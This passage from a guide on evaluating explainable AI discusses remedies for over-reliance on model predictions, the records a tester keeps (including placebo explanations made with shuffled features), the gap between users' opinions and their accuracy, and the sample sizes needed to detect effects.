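One remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the prediction, as in the third house-price experiment. This makes them look at the case, but it takes more time and doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, people who saw the prediction after a delay had an average error of 8.5, about the same as those who saw it at once. The unusual-apartment warning is quicker for the user, but it requires a second program to recognise unusual cases.

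Another approach is to show people the evidence for and against an answer. Bansal and colleagues highlighted words that supported each answer, but only when the model's confidence was below about 89%. People then agreed with the model less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. On the beer reviews, the 25 low-confidence cases included seven of the model's eight mistakes and 18 correct predictions, so encouraging doubt about all 25 only helps if people can tell which seven are wrong.

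*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. It hypothesizes that this will reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance by as much.

### What to record

Before claiming that an explanation works, a tester should have:

- accuracy for all four results, with confidence scores shown to both groups that see predictions if the real system will show them
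- each person's first answer, the advice and the final answer, so that helpful and harmful changes of mind can be counted separately
- acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, and the model's error rate in the test and in real use
- the time each decision took
- the participants' expertise, practice and feedback
- results with a deliberately wrong explanation.

The last item works like a placebo. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. If people do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, any benefit doesn't come from the explanations' content.

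Users may find an explanation helpful even when it doesn't improve their decisions, so their opinions can't replace these records. On the beer reviews, one group saw phrases that a researcher had highlighted. The phrases supported both answers when the model's confidence was low and only the model's answer otherwise. In this group, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores, but the highlights didn't make them significantly more accurate.

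Before recruiting anyone, a tester can also compare the main features in explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends this comparison and notes that these features may overlap. If the two sets of explanations look alike, users will need other knowledge to spot the errors.

The test must also include enough people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two separate groups, each group needs about 16 / d² people. Detecting a difference of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, while detecting Haag's average of 0.09 requires nearly 2,000. Fewer people are needed if each person works under both conditions. If a trial with 50 people per group finds no significant difference, that is therefore only weak evidence that the explanation is useless. If such a trial finds a large gain,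 the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.
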